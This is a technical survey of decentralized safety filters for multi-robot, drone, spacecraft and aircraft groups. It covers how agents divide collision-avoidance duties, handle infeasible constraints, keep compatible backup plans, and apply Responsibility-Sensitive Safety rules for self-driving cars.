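Lederer and colleagues therefore add a backup. They assume the group has a joint policy known to be safe with some margin. An agent that finds no worst-case action may deviate from its part of that policy, but may use at most an equal share of the margin. Agents don't need to communicate to decide whether to use the backup. If any agent finds a worst-case action, that agent alone makes the step safe. If none does, they all use the backup, and their combined deviations stay within the margin.

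Because the disturbances are random, the guarantee is a probability, and it weakens over time. The chance of leaving the safe region within $K$ steps is at most

$$1-\big(1-e^{-\beta(\kappa h(x_0)+\varepsilon)}\big)\big(1-e^{-\beta\varepsilon}\big)^{K-1},$$

where $x_0$ is the starting state. With $\beta\varepsilon = 5$, the limit over 100 steps is about 49%. In their simulations, Lederer and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to zero, and the formula then gives 100% for anything beyond one step. The evidence for those runs is therefore how the agents behaved, since the theorem promises nothing at that setting.

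Assuming the worst about other agents could restrict each agent too much, but Lederer and colleagues expect this assumption to matter only near unsafe states, because a safety filter should not affect normal operation in most safe states anyway. The line example partly supports this, since a robot that assumes the worst may still drive at full speed when the margin is 2 m or more, just as it may with equal shares. In one of their simulations, two agents pulled a mass on springs towards a target, and the filter performed almost as well as a centralized one. In another, agents had to avoid collisions, and the worst-case assumption barely reduced accuracy with two or three agents but reduced it more with four. The researchers say that the method is limited to small groups, since every agent must know the state of all the others and the computation grows quickly.

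In a crowd, agents are near one another most of the time. Kim and colleagues tested a different worst-case filter, which treats each neighbour as an obstacle that might move in the most dangerous way. When 20 or 30 robots started in a square 11 m wide, fewer than 5% reached their goals, and many froze on the way. With shares set by ability, 95% of 20 robots and 90% of 30 reached their goals. At 30 robots, though, the worst-case filter led to fewer violations of the safety distance, with 1.4 to 3.2 per run compared with 5.1 for shares set by ability.

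### What one non-complying agent does

The methods ask for different kinds of knowledge and different amounts of trust.

| Method | Movement | What each agent must know | What the others must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, as in Zhong and colleagues | Drones with limited acceleration and turning rates | Neighbours' positions and velocities | Meet their half |
| Shares by braking ability, Wang and colleagues | Acceleration in any direction, up to a limit | The same, plus a low estimate of each neighbour's limit | Meet their share |
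| Shares by present ability, Kim and colleagues | Five types of ground robot | Also each neighbour's type, heading and intended velocity | Meet their share, computed from the same data |
| Auction, Autenrieb and Spiller | Acceleration in any direction, up to a limit | Neighbours' positions, velocities and bids | Enforce the rule if they win, and match the winner's estimate if they lose |
| Worst case, Lederer and colleagues | Any, given a probability model of the motion | The state of the whole group | Nothing, or in backup mode all keep close to the safe policy |

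A single agent that ignores its share voids the guarantee for every pair it belongs to. Suppose the margin on the line is 1 m and robot 2 keeps driving toward robot 1 at 1 m/s. The margin is gone after 0.8 seconds if robot 1 uses its full allowance of $h/2$, and after one second if robot 1 stops immediately. Robot 1 complies in both cases, since equal shares never require it to retreat while any margin remains. Pairs without robot 2 keep their guarantee unless avoiding robot 2 forces one of their members to violate its own share.

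In an auction, the damage depends on which agent misbehaves. An excused agent has no rule to break, so it does harm only if it accelerates towards the winner harder than the winner expected. If the winner fails to act, neither agent enforces the rule for that pair. Agents could also cheat by overstating their bids, which the auction doesn't check. An agent that always did this would rarely have to give way.

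Worst-case anticipation still works when an agent disobeys the rule, but only if that agent stays within the limits the others assumed. If robot 2 could in fact drive at 1.5 m/s, a cautious robot 1 that started with a margin of 1 m would lose that margin after about 1.1 seconds. The backup mode of Lederer and colleagues has no such tolerance for disobedience. It applies when no agent can keep the group safe alone, and one agent that strays too far from the safe policy can use up the whole group's margin.

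Even where worst-case anticipation works, it favours the agent that does not comply. If robot 2 keeps advancing at 1 m/s, robot 1 backs away faster and faster until it is moving at almost the same speed, just over a metre ahead. Robot 2 can keep to its path, while robot 1 stays safe only until it backs into a wall or another robot.

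## What happens when one agent cannot meet all its safety duties at once?

An agent with one neighbour can usually meet its responsibility share, but one with several neighbours may have no action that meets all its shares at once, even if it could meet each one on its own. Engineers call such a set of safety requirements infeasible.

### Three robots on a line

Suppose robot B is between robots A and C on a line, and each can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² in either direction. To stay safe, A and B must accelerate apart by at least 1.0 m/s², and B and C by at least 0.6 m/s². If each pair splits its requirement equally, B must accelerate right by at least 0.5 m/s² to get away from A and left by at least 0.3 m/s² to get away from C, which is impossible however strong its motor is.

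The group still has a safe option. If A takes all of the first duty and C takes all of the second, A accelerates left at 1.0, C accelerates right at 0.6, and B doesn't need to do anything. No other division works. If B kept even a small part of its duty towards A, it would have to accelerate towards C, and B isn't allowed to do that even when its share of the second duty is zero.

Such conflicts become more likely as a group grows, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of controls. In the drone model of Zhong and colleagues, each drone has three controls, which set its acceleration, pitch rate and turn rate. Seven drones form 21 pairs and have 21 controls, while 150 drones form 11,175 pairs and have only 450 controls. The rules won't necessarily contradict one another in a larger group, but there are many more ways they could.

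Setting shares by ability, as Kim and colleagues do, helps only partly. Their method checks one pair of robots at a time, so a robot can still receive duties that it could meet individually but not all at once. In their simulations with 30 robots, vehicles that can only drive forwards had no permissible action in 6.6% of control steps, down from 13.5% under equal shares. For robots that can accelerate in any direction, the figure was about 0.2% under both methods.

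### Five spacecraft and the Sun

Dunlap and colleagues' simulation of five small spacecraft inspecting a passive one shows how often such conflicts can occur. Each inspecting craft weighed 12 kg and had weak thrusters that produced at most 1 newton along each axis. The craft had to avoid collisions, even if they lost power and drifted for 500 seconds. They also had to slow down near the passive craft, stay within 1 km of it and keep their sensors pointed at least 30 degrees away from the Sun.

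The line between any two inspectors also had to stay at least 30 degrees away from the Sun, in case one needed to turn and inspect the other. This rule applied all the time, although in the simulation the inspectors always pointed at the passive craft.

The researchers drew 2,000 starting states that broke no rule and ran each for 500 seconds, first with one central filter for all five craft and then with a separate filter on each craft. A run failed if any craft broke a rule or if a filter found no permissible action. Every run succeeded with the central filter, but 181 failed with the separate filters, a success rate of 90.95%.

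All 181 failures came from the Sun rule for pairs. Its formula assumes that a craft can accelerate away from the forbidden zone at full thrust, but a craft caught between conflicting rules needs some of that thrust to satisfy the others. With separate filters, each craft had the others' positions and velocities but not their next actions or the other rules limiting them, so it kept relying on thrust that a constrained neighbour could not deliver. The central filter took all the rules into account at once and adjusted the other craft to compensate.

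When Dunlap and colleagues removed the Sun rule for pairs and repeated the same 2,000 runs, the separate filters also succeeded in all of them. Removing the rule was acceptable because it only protects a sensor if one inspector turns to look at another. Operators could not drop the collision rule in the same way.

In one longer simulation, which also used a primary controller designed to break the rules, both arrangements kept the craft safe throughout. That run did not reveal a fault that affected one starting state in eleven. Because tests can miss faults in this way, the central filter's perfect record over 2,000 samples is strong evidence but not proof.

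### Measuring demand against supply

When no action meets all the rules, a standard filter's only output is that no solution was found. Engineers can't tell from this which rules conflict, or whether to change the rules, the motors or the shares. Sah and Keshavan devised a test that shows both by comparing what the rules require with what the agents' motors can supply.

With many agents, each rule $k$ has the same form as the joint inequality for two robots, $\sum_i g_{ki}u_i + b_k \ge 0$. Give every rule a weight $\lambda_k$, where the weights are not negative and sum to one, and take the weighted average of the rules. Any action that satisfies all the rules also satisfies this average. So if the agents cannot satisfy the average even when each pushes as hard as it can in its favour, no action satisfies all the rules. The feasibility reserve $M$ is what the agents have left over under the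 least favourable weights:

$$M = \min_{\lambda}\left[\ \sum_k \lambda_k b_k \;+\; \sum_i \max_{u_i}\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k g_{ki}\Big)u_i\ \right].$$

The first sum is the demand, which is negative when the rules require action, and the second is the supply. Sah and Keshavan prove that a safe joint action exists exactly when $M \ge 0$. They call this test a certificate because the weights show why a set of rules cannot be met.

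Equal weights on the two rules are the least favourable for the three robots. The average demand is (1.0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. A and C can each supply half of their 1 m/s², for a total of 1.0. B supplies nothing, because any acceleration that helps it with one neighbour hurts it equally with the other. The reserve is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the group has a safe joint action. If A and B had to accelerate apart by 1.5 instead of 1.0, the demand would be 1.05 and the reserve −0.05, and no joint action could meet both rules.

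The two terms also show which repairs can work. Under the standard construction, changing $\alpha$ affects only the demand, because $\alpha$ sets how boldly agents may approach one another. Stronger motors raise the supply only if they are on the right agents. In the example with 1.5, a 10% stronger motor on A or C would bring the reserve back to zero, but a stronger motor on B would have no effect.

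In some positions, more power does not help. Sah and Keshavan give the example of vehicles at the corners of a regular polygon, each facing along the circle that passes through the corners. Weighting all the pair rules equally requires each vehicle to accelerate directly outward, but vehicles that can accelerate only along their heading have to turn first. How often moving vehicles get into such positions is unknown.

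The rules with a positive weight are the ones in conflict, and there are usually few of them. Sah and Keshavan collected 52 conflicts from simulations with 6 to 16 vehicles, in which the filter was enforcing between 8 and 78 pair rules at once. The certificate identified 1.4 pairs on average. Relaxing the rule for the pair it identified made the remaining rules feasible in 94% of cases, compared with 4% to 6% when relaxing the rule for the closest pair or the pair with the smallest margin. In the other three cases, a second conflict remained after the first was resolved.

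The 94% figure measures whether the other rules became feasible, not whether the vehicles stayed apart. The named pair lacks full protection while its rule is relaxed. Instead of accepting that risk, an engineer could use the certificate to find what caused the conflict, then give the pair's duties to other agents or slow the group down.

### Choosing shares by linear program

The three-robot example was infeasible only because of how the robots divided their duties. Sah and Keshavan therefore let a computer choose the shares. For each agent and each of its rules, they calculate a local margin, the amount by which the agent's action exceeds its share. They then look for the shares $\theta_{ki}$ and actions $u_i$ that make the smallest margin $t$ as large as possible:

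$$\max_{t,\theta,u}\ t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_{ki}b_k + g_{ki}u_i \ge t,\qquad \sum_i \theta_{ki}=1,\qquad \theta_{ki}\ge 0,$$

with every action within its agent's limits. If those limits are simple ranges or other shapes with flat sides, this is a linear program, which computers solve quickly and exactly. If the best $t$ is zero or more, every agent can meet its shares. The program then sends out only the shares, and each agent picks the permitted action closest to its own plan.

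In the example, B's margin is −0.4 at best with equal shares, because accelerating to the right at 0.1 leaves it 0.4 short of each duty. The linear program assigns both duties to A and C, which raises the smallest margin to zero.

A negative result does not always mean that the group is in danger. Suppose A and B must accelerate apart by 1.2 m/s², and B and C by 0.6. A can accelerate left at only 1.0, so B has to accelerate right by at least 0.2. This is safe for the group, because C can accelerate right at 1.0, which is 0.8 more than B. But no division into shares allows this. Shares cannot be negative, so B may never accelerate towards C, and C cannot take more than 100% of the second duty. Sah and Keshavan describe this gap, where $M \ge 0$ but the best $t$ is negative, as a drawback of decentralization.

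Tests of the method used simulated vehicles that accelerate only along their heading. Groups of 6 to 12 vehicles started close together in a square 5.2 m wide and drove to random goals, so their paths crossed constantly. Each way of setting shares was tested on the same 160 tasks with identical vehicles and the same 160 additional tasks with vehicles whose maximum acceleration varied up to fourfold.

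With equal shares, at least one vehicle's filter had no solution in about 50% of control steps. With shares from the linear program, this fell to about 6%, close to the 5.6% to 6.8% of a central filter. The difference grew with the number of vehicles. Among identical vehicles, the infeasibility rate rose from 27% with 6 vehicles to 69% with 12 under equal shares, but only from 5% to 7% under the linear program. In the mixed fleets, vehicles came closer than the safety distance in 118 of 160 runs with equal shares and in 24 of 160 with the linear program.

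The improvement is large, but 24 of the 160 runs (15%) were still unsafe, in a test that the researchers designed to produce dense conflict. Unlike equal shares, the linear program also needs a coordinator. The vehicles choose their own actions, but 50 times a second the coordinator has to gather the positions and velocities of the whole group, compute the split and send it back before the situation changes. Sah and Keshavan did not test the method on hardware, where delays and lost messages would matter.

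The certificate also covers only the present instant, so a group that has a safe action now may have none a second later. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) deals with this by keeping a backup for each connected group of robots, so that its filter always has at least one permissible choice.

### What one robot can do alone

The robot must still act when no permissible action exists. The table compares four responses for the example in which B is standing still, A and B must accelerate apart at 1.5 m/s², and B and C must accelerate apart at 0.6 m/s². In the first three rows, A and C each provide exactly half of the acceleration their pair needs, moving away from B at 0.75 m/s² and 0.3 m/s² respectively.

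| Response | A and B fall short by (m/s²) | B and C fall short by (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| B brakes, which for a stationary robot means doing nothing | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| B meets its duty towards A and gives up its duty towards C | 0 | 1.05 |
| B takes the action with the smallest worst violation | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| All three coordinate, with A and C at full power | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Acting alone, B can only move the shortfall from one neighbour to the other, and the total stays at 1.05. A and C have enough unused power to remove nine-tenths of that total, but they don't use it because they have met their own shares and do not know that B has failed to meet its own. The separate filters on the spacecraft failed for much the same reason.

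Braking is the simplest response, and Kim and colleagues use it whenever a robot has no permissible action. It lowers the speed of any collision and needs no further calculation. But it doesn't account for the neighbours' positions, so a robot may brake when another is coming up behind it.

### Relaxing a rule

Another common response is to let the filter break some rules by a limited amount. *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) adds a slack variable to each pair rule, which sets how far the action may fall short of that rule. The filter penalizes all slack, but more heavily for more critical neighbours, so it mainly violates the less critical rules.

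This always gives an answer, and a sensible one if some rules really matter less than others. It can be dangerous when all the rules prevent collisions, as the second row of the table shows. By fully protecting its distance from A, B accelerates towards C faster than C accelerates away. A neighbour that was less critical a moment ago may then become the most critical.

Zhong and colleagues avoid this by keeping the collision rules strict and making only an additional rule breakable, one meant to prevent conflicts. B's duties clash because it has neighbours on both sides, whereas A, at the end of the line, has both neighbours on the same side and can move away from both at once. In three dimensions, Zhong and colleagues divide the space around each drone into eight parts along its own axes. They prove that the collision rules cannot contradict one another if, for every drone, all the others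 lie in just one of its eight parts.

A drone in the middle of a crowd cannot meet this condition, so each drone only tries to come close to it by keeping its neighbours on the side away from its goal. The filter allows a shortfall but penalises it. The proof also leaves out the limits on acceleration and turning, so a drone may be physically unable to follow the rules even when they are compatible with each other.

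In simulations with 150 drones, the additional rule reduced conflicts without eliminating them:

| Scenario with 150 drones | Infeasible steps per drone, equal shares | With the additional rule | Drones arriving without collision, equal shares | With the additional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fly towards one point | 242 | 194 | 91.6% | 95.9% |
| Two rings fly through each other | 140 | 69 | 94.1% | 100% |
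| Two groups meet head-on | 215 | 164 | 89.1% | 95.6% |

The benefit was smaller in sparser traffic. When 50 drones met head-on, 98.0% arrived safely with the additional rule and 97.9% without it. An infeasible step, in which a drone has no permissible action, need not lead to a collision. In the scenario with two rings, each drone had about 69 such steps on average, yet every drone arrived. The safety distances include some margin, and most conflicts pass quickly.

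Zhong and colleagues also flew groups of four, six and eight small drones indoors, with cameras tracking their positions, and none collided. These groups were far smaller than the simulated ones in which the benefit was clearest.

### Taking the least-violating move

The method in the third row of the table treats all neighbours alike and keeps the worst violation as small as possible. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, tested a filter of this kind in simulated swarms that form pictures, mostly with 34 drones but sometimes with up to 300.

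Each drone draws a line halfway between itself and each nearby drone, and stays on its own side, far enough from the line to allow for its size and random errors in its motion. The area that remains is its safety cell. Cells never overlap, so drones that stay in their cells cannot collide, even though they have no information about each other's next moves. Horaira proves that this holds even when drones fail or join without warning, as long as every drone can reach a point in its cell.

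Random errors can push two drones closer together than the filter intended. In a dense jam, this may leave a drone's cell empty. The filter then compares staying put, moving to the last point its search reached, and stepping away from the neighbours, and picks the option whose worst violation is smallest.

In one test, all 720 runs ended in collisions without the filter, and none did with it. Across all experiments with Horaira's main controller, drones overlapped in 5 of 21,088 runs. Each overlap lasted one or two time steps and was less than 1% of a drone's diameter. Four of the five runs were jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones, where the filter had to take the least-violating move thousands of times. The fifth had 34 drones and four times the usual random error. A replay showed that its overlap happened in the same step that the filter found no safe point.

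This is a good record for a fallback without a guarantee. However, the rate of about 1 in 4,200 comes mostly from small swarms in which the cells were rarely empty, so it is weak evidence about the risk in a jam. Horaira considers a filter that stays safe in jams an open problem. The simulation was also two-dimensional, and the drones knew their neighbours' positions exactly.

How often jams formed depended on how the swarm assigned drones to places in the picture. With one assignment method, a drone's claim to a place never expired, so the place stayed blocked if the drone failed. More drones then waited in the same spot, and overlaps occurred in 46 of 4,262 runs, about 45 times as often. The largest overlap was 17% of a drone's diameter. The safety filter was the same in both cases. Even with a central planner that assigned every place optimally, overlaps occurred in 2 of 4,742 runs, in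 swarms of 200 drones, because each drone's filter still acted alone.

### Coordinating the violation

In the last row of the table, A and C learn about B's problem and use their spare power. Sah and Keshavan's linear program does something similar. If no split works, the vehicles carry out the actions the program found while looking for one. These actions keep the smallest local margin as high as possible. In 87 simulated runs, 6.1% of steps were infeasible when each vehicle relaxed its own rules, compared with 4.3% under this method. In the 24 runs where this situation arose, the rate fell from 17.3% to 10.7%.

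These actions are not always the best available, because the program still measures success by shares. In the example with duties of 1.2 and 0.6, it would have B accelerate right at only 0.07 m/s², which leaves A and B 0.13 short of satisfying their rule. Any value from 0.2 to 0.4 would satisfy both rules if A and C used full power. The program already has the data for the whole group, so a central filter could use it to find such an action when the shares fail.

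Coordination also raises the question of whether many small violations are better than one large one. *Time-To-Reach Separation and Safety Filtering* (Low, Aloor and colleagues, 2026) studies eight air taxis that cannot stop in mid-air as they merge into a flight corridor. It compares separate filters, a central filter and a priority scheme that gives right of way to the aircraft closest in time to the corridor.

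The priority scheme has three stages. First, the aircraft with priority keeps to its plan and the other gives way. If that is impossible, both take avoiding action. If that also fails, the filter relaxes the separation rule, which always allows a solution. Each aircraft broadcasts its chosen action so that those choosing later can take it into account.

In one set of 100 scenarios, the aircraft also spaced out their arrival times in advance. The central filter then had the least time in violation, 0.04% of total flight time, compared with 0.06% for the priority scheme and 0.12% for separate filters. But it also had the fewest runs without a violation, 93 compared with 96 and 95. Low and colleagues explain that the central filter spreads the burden over all the aircraft, which makes violations milder but more frequent. The differences in the number of runs without a violation are too small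 to establish a ranking. The central filter also took about 36 milliseconds of computing time per aircraft at each step, compared with 4 or 5 for the others.

Without the spacing, each aircraft flew to the corridor as fast as it could. The central filter then had violations during 0.74% of flight time and only 72 clean runs, compared with 0.19% and 90 for separate filters. With no filter, spacing alone raised the number of clean runs from 19 to 43. Under the central filter, spacing delayed the last aircraft's arrival at the corridor from 81 to 96 seconds on average.

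## Can a group hold compatible backup plans in advance?

A safety filter has to find a safe action at every step, and in a crowd there may be none. Another approach is to store a backup plan in advance and allow a new action only if the group will still have a backup plan afterward. For a single machine, the plan may be as simple as braking to a standstill. In a group, the plans also have to be compatible, because an aircraft's escape route is useless if another aircraft's route crosses it at the same moment.

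### One plan for the whole group

In the Black-Box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues, the group counts as one large machine. Its state includes the position and velocity of every agent, and each command contains an instruction for every agent. A central monitor stores a sequence of commands that it has already found to be safe. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The primary controller proposes a command for the whole group.
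2. The backup controller builds a candidate sequence that starts with this command and ends in a situation the group can maintain forever.
3. The monitor simulates the candidate and checks every agent and every pair of agents.
4. If the candidate passes, it replaces the stored sequence. If it fails or arrives too late, the monitor keeps the old sequence.
5. The group carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the monitor deletes that command. If only one command is left, the group repeats it indefinitely.

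As long as the candidates pass, the group does exactly what the primary controller proposes. After a rejection, the primary controller regains control as soon as a new candidate passes.

In one simulation, seven robots start on a circle and have to cross to the opposite side. The researchers made both controllers unreliable by cutting their calculations short. At step 11, the backup controller produced a candidate sequence in which two robots' paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the robots left the circle safely by following the sequence stored one step earlier.

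### Safety with two faulty controllers

The induction for a single machine also works for a group. A sequence of commands is permanently safe if the group stays within its limits when it follows the sequence and then repeats the last command forever, under every disturbance the model allows. The monitor replaces a permanently safe sequence only with another one, and what remains after each command is still permanently safe.

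The proof assumes nothing about either controller, but it requires a correct monitor, an accurate model of how the agents move, and a permanently safe sequence at the start. Robots at rest have one because they can stay where they are. The first plan for the aircraft described below was for all of them to fly in clockwise circles forever.

Safety alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that rejected everything would leave the aircraft circling. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove when the primary controller is never overridden. This happens under three conditions:

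- Every command from the primary controller leaves the group in a state from which a permanently safe sequence exists.
- The backup controller always finds such a sequence if there is one that starts with the proposed command.
- The monitor accepts every permanently safe sequence.

A poor backup controller therefore makes the group less efficient but not less safe.

### Up to fifteen F-16s

Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture on simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced on a circle and flew towards its centre at the same height and speed. The primary controller sent each one straight across, so they would all have collided in the middle. The backup controller was a compressed neural-network version of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for larger drones. Each aircraft ran this pairwise logic against every other one.

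With three aircraft and only the pairwise logic, two passed 175 ft apart, below the 500 ft threshold for a near collision. When the monitor instead checked the plans for all three aircraft together, with a required distance of 1,500 ft, the closest approach was 1,602 ft. With fifteen aircraft, the pairwise logic led to a collision, while the jointly checked plans kept every pair at least 1,500.5 ft apart. The fifteen aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

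Four aircraft stayed safe under both the pairwise logic and the joint check. The pairwise logic kept them 5,342 ft apart, while with the joint check they came within 1,600 ft of each other and stayed closer to their direct routes.

One monitor checks the whole group by simulating all the aircraft together, and every aircraft has to carry out its part of the resulting plan. The results do not show that fifteen aircraft, each with its own monitor, would be safe, because each monitor might approve a plan that works only if the other aircraft keep to their old plans. The evidence also comes from a few symmetrical scenarios.

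Computing time could also be a problem. On the researchers' laptop, the flight model ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that rate, a single processor would need about 16 seconds to simulate one minute of flight for fifteen aircraft, but the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. If a check finishes late, the group safely follows its stored plan, though frequent delays would leave the primary controller with little influence.

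A single monitor gives all the aircraft the same position estimates, but those estimates can be wrong. Mehmood and colleagues account for this by simulating the range of positions each agent might occupy. For seven robots whose measured position and velocity could each be off by 0.1 units, the simulation took 1.5 milliseconds. The range widens as the plan runs because the stored commands don't correct for errors. After three seconds, the velocity error alone adds 0.3 units to the uncertainty in position.

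An aircraft that ignores its commands is harder to deal with. The monitor would have to treat its movements as a disturbance and find a plan for the others that is safe whatever that aircraft does. In dense traffic, such a plan may not exist.

### Sending back only some of the agents

In the original architecture, a conflict between two robots sends the whole group back to the stored sequence. The 2024 journal version, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, by Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, lets the other robots carry on where possible. The monitor replaces one robot's part of the rejected candidate with that robot's part of the stored sequence, then checks the combined plan. If the check fails, it also replaces another robot's part. In the worst case it replaces every part, and the result is the stored sequence, which is safe.

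The monitor has to check every mixture of the stored and new plans, because parts of two safe plans may be incompatible. Suppose the stored plan sends robot A left and robot B right, and the new one sends A right and B left. If only A switches back to the stored plan, both robots go left.

Sheikhi and colleagues tested the change on robots crossing a circle and measured how many had reached their destinations after 200 steps:

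| Robots in the group | Arrived when all go back together | Arrived when only some go back |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

Without the change, large groups kept alternating between crossing the circle and retreating from it. The original paper showed a run in which all twelve robots arrived despite ten rejections, but the table suggests this was unusual. The new method needs more computation, since the monitor may have to run one check per robot. Sheikhi and colleagues also warn that the method may not suit tasks that all agents must complete together or not at all.

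### Separate plans that agents share by radio

*R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) uses no central monitor. Each vehicle stores its own plan and sends it to its neighbours. The plan takes the vehicle towards its goal for a while and then into a holding circle. A vehicle may adopt a new plan only if that plan avoids all its neighbours' plans and holding circles. Otherwise it continues with the old one. The induction is similar to the one for Black-Box Simplex, except that each step changes one vehicle's plan while its neighbours keep theirs.

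A vehicle can check only the plans it receives, so its radio must reach every vehicle that might get in its way. To limit that distance, each plan has to stay within a radius $R$ of the place where the vehicle made it. Suppose vehicle 1 has since moved to the edge of its circle. Its plan may still take it to the opposite edge, $2R$ from where it is now. Vehicle 2, which is making a new plan, may travel up to $R$ towards it. If the two must stay a distance $\delta$ apart, vehicle 2 needs to hear from every vehicle within

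$$R_{\text{radio}} = 3R + \delta.$$

With a radio range of 16 units and a minimum distance of 0.5, each plan can extend about 5.2 units from its starting point.

The proof assumes that messages arrive instantly and that no two neighbours change their plans at the same moment. If two did, each would check its new plan against the other's old one, and both might move into the same gap. The same conflict could arise when agents make their first plans. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), an earlier version of the method, has agents make these plans one after another, and it describes its results as a proof of concept. Under R3R, a vehicle may join only after it has found a plan compatible with its neighbours' plans.

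Vielmetti and colleagues simulated groups of 8 to 128 vehicles that fly at constant speed and cannot stop. They ran each scenario five times, and no two vehicles came too close to each other. All the vehicles reached their goals except in the scenario with 128, where 97% did and the rest blocked one another.

The guarantee holds only if each vehicle flies the plan it has sent out. If one leaves its plan, its neighbours' checks are no longer valid. A faulty position sensor can cause a vehicle to leave its plan without detecting the error.

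### Agents that switch on their own

Agents can also do without shared plans. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent its own primary controller, backup controller and monitor. An agent needs only its neighbours' positions and velocities. Each pair of agents has a barrier function that is based on both agents braking as hard as they can.

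The monitor checks one time step ahead, assuming that its own agent follows the primary controller and that each neighbour takes the most dangerous action it can. If any barrier function could become negative, the backup controller takes over. To prevent chatter (rapid switching between the two controllers), the monitor returns control to the primary controller only when all the barrier functions would stay positive for several steps, even if every agent, including its own, took the most dangerous action.

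The backup controller ignores the task and tries to increase the barrier functions as fast as possible, with most weight on those closest to zero. It must also meet an equal share of each joint inequality. Agents do not announce which controller they are using, so the proof has to cover every combination for a pair:

- If both use their primary controllers, each monitor has checked that the next step is safe whatever the other does.
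- If both use their backup controllers, each meets half of the joint inequality, and the halves add up.
- If only one uses its backup controller, the other's monitor has already allowed for anything that backup controller might do.

All agents must update at the same time and measure their neighbours accurately. The backup controller must also find a permissible action whenever it is in control, because it has no stored plan to use instead.

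In the simulations, the backup controllers did not always find a permissible action. The primary controller followed well-known rules that make robots move together like a flock of birds. With 15 robots, these rules alone led to violations of the minimum distance. Switching between the primary and backup controllers prevented any violations in 100 runs, and the backup controllers were in charge only 3.4% of the time. With 30 robots, 27 of 100 runs with switching had at least one collision. The backup controllers found no permissible action in only 0.02% of the states in which they were in charge, but in a long run with many robots, that was often enough to cause a collision.

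Mehmood, Roy and colleagues then made each agent switch earlier, as soon as its range of permissible actions became too small. With a low threshold, one run in 100 had a collision, and the time under backup control rose from 4.8% to 6.8%. A higher threshold raised that time to 9.4%, and none of the 100 runs had a collision, though the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%.

In another test, eight robots drove through four rows of waypoints on collision courses, and all kept their distance from one another. In a small electricity network, switching kept the voltages within limits that they would otherwise have exceeded. Each limit applied to the voltage at a single point, so this study did not test whether the shares of a joint rule add up.

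Suppose one robot's monitor fails and its primary controller keeps driving it toward a neighbour. The neighbour still switches to its backup controller in time, because its own monitor allows for the worst case in the next step. But that backup controller does only half of what is needed to keep them apart, so the robots may collide. They may also collide if both overestimate the gap between them, because both then switch too late.

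### A braking plan that everyone can predict

If all agents follow the same rule for making backup plans, they can work out one another's plans without exchanging messages. In *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (Schildbach, 2025), every robot's backup plan is to brake in a straight line until it stops. The plan depends only on the robot's position and velocity and on braking parameters that are the same for all robots, so each robot can calculate every robot's plan from its own sensor readings.

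For each moment of these braking plans, a robot places a plane halfway between its own predicted position and each neighbour's. It may take any action that leaves it with a new braking plan on its own side of all these planes, with room for its radius. Horaira's drones divide space in a similar way, but using their current positions rather than the positions Schildbach's robots would have at each moment while braking.

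If every robot does this, no two robots can collide while following their new braking plans, because at each moment a plane separates the two robots in each pair. At the next step, the robots draw new planes between these plans, and a robot that brakes will stay on its own side. Every robot therefore always has a permissible action, however many neighbours it has, provided it had one at the start.

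In Schildbach's simulations, the robots had a radius of 1 m, a top speed of 3 m/s and a maximum deceleration of 3 m/s². At top speed, each needs 1.5 m to stop, so two robots approaching head-on must start braking while their centres are at least 5 m apart. Five robots moved between random targets for 80 seconds, and in another test they passed through a bottleneck. None collided, though they sometimes blocked one another. All the assumptions of the proof held in these tests, so they show little about how the method would work with real sensors.

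The rule doesn't protect against a robot that doesn't brake. If two robots are 5 m apart at top speed and only one of them brakes, they collide after 0.6 seconds at a closing speed of 4.2 m/s. Robots can also collide when one has weaker brakes than the others assume.

The effect of differing perceptions depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose each robot believes the other is 0.4 m farther away than it is. Each then places the plane 0.2 m too far from itself, and together they may come 0.4 m too close. If one overestimates the distance by 0.4 m and the other underestimates it by the same amount, the errors cancel. Engineers could therefore increase the radius in the formula to allow for the largest likely error. Schildbach leaves sensor noise, unsynchronized clocks and robots of different types to future work.

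### Rules of the road for self-driving cars

Cars on public roads have different brakes, and people drive most of them. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driving technology company, propose a common rule for this setting. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses mathematically the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others.

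The simplest case is a car that follows another in the same lane. Its distance is safe if it could avoid a collision even if the front car suddenly braked hard. The minimum is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}},$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond and may in the meantime accelerate by up to $a_{\text{acc}}$. The first two terms are the distance it covers in that time. The third is its braking distance at a deceleration of $a_{\text{rear}}$, and the last is the front car's braking distance if it brakes at $a_{\text{front}}$.

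Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, the response time is half a second, and the three accelerations are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The rear car then needs about 65 m to stop and the front car 25 m, so the safe distance is about 40 m.

If the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake at $a_{\text{rear}}$ or harder once the response time has passed, and continue until the distance is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the distance is safe. The front car only has to avoid braking harder than $a_{\text{front}}$.

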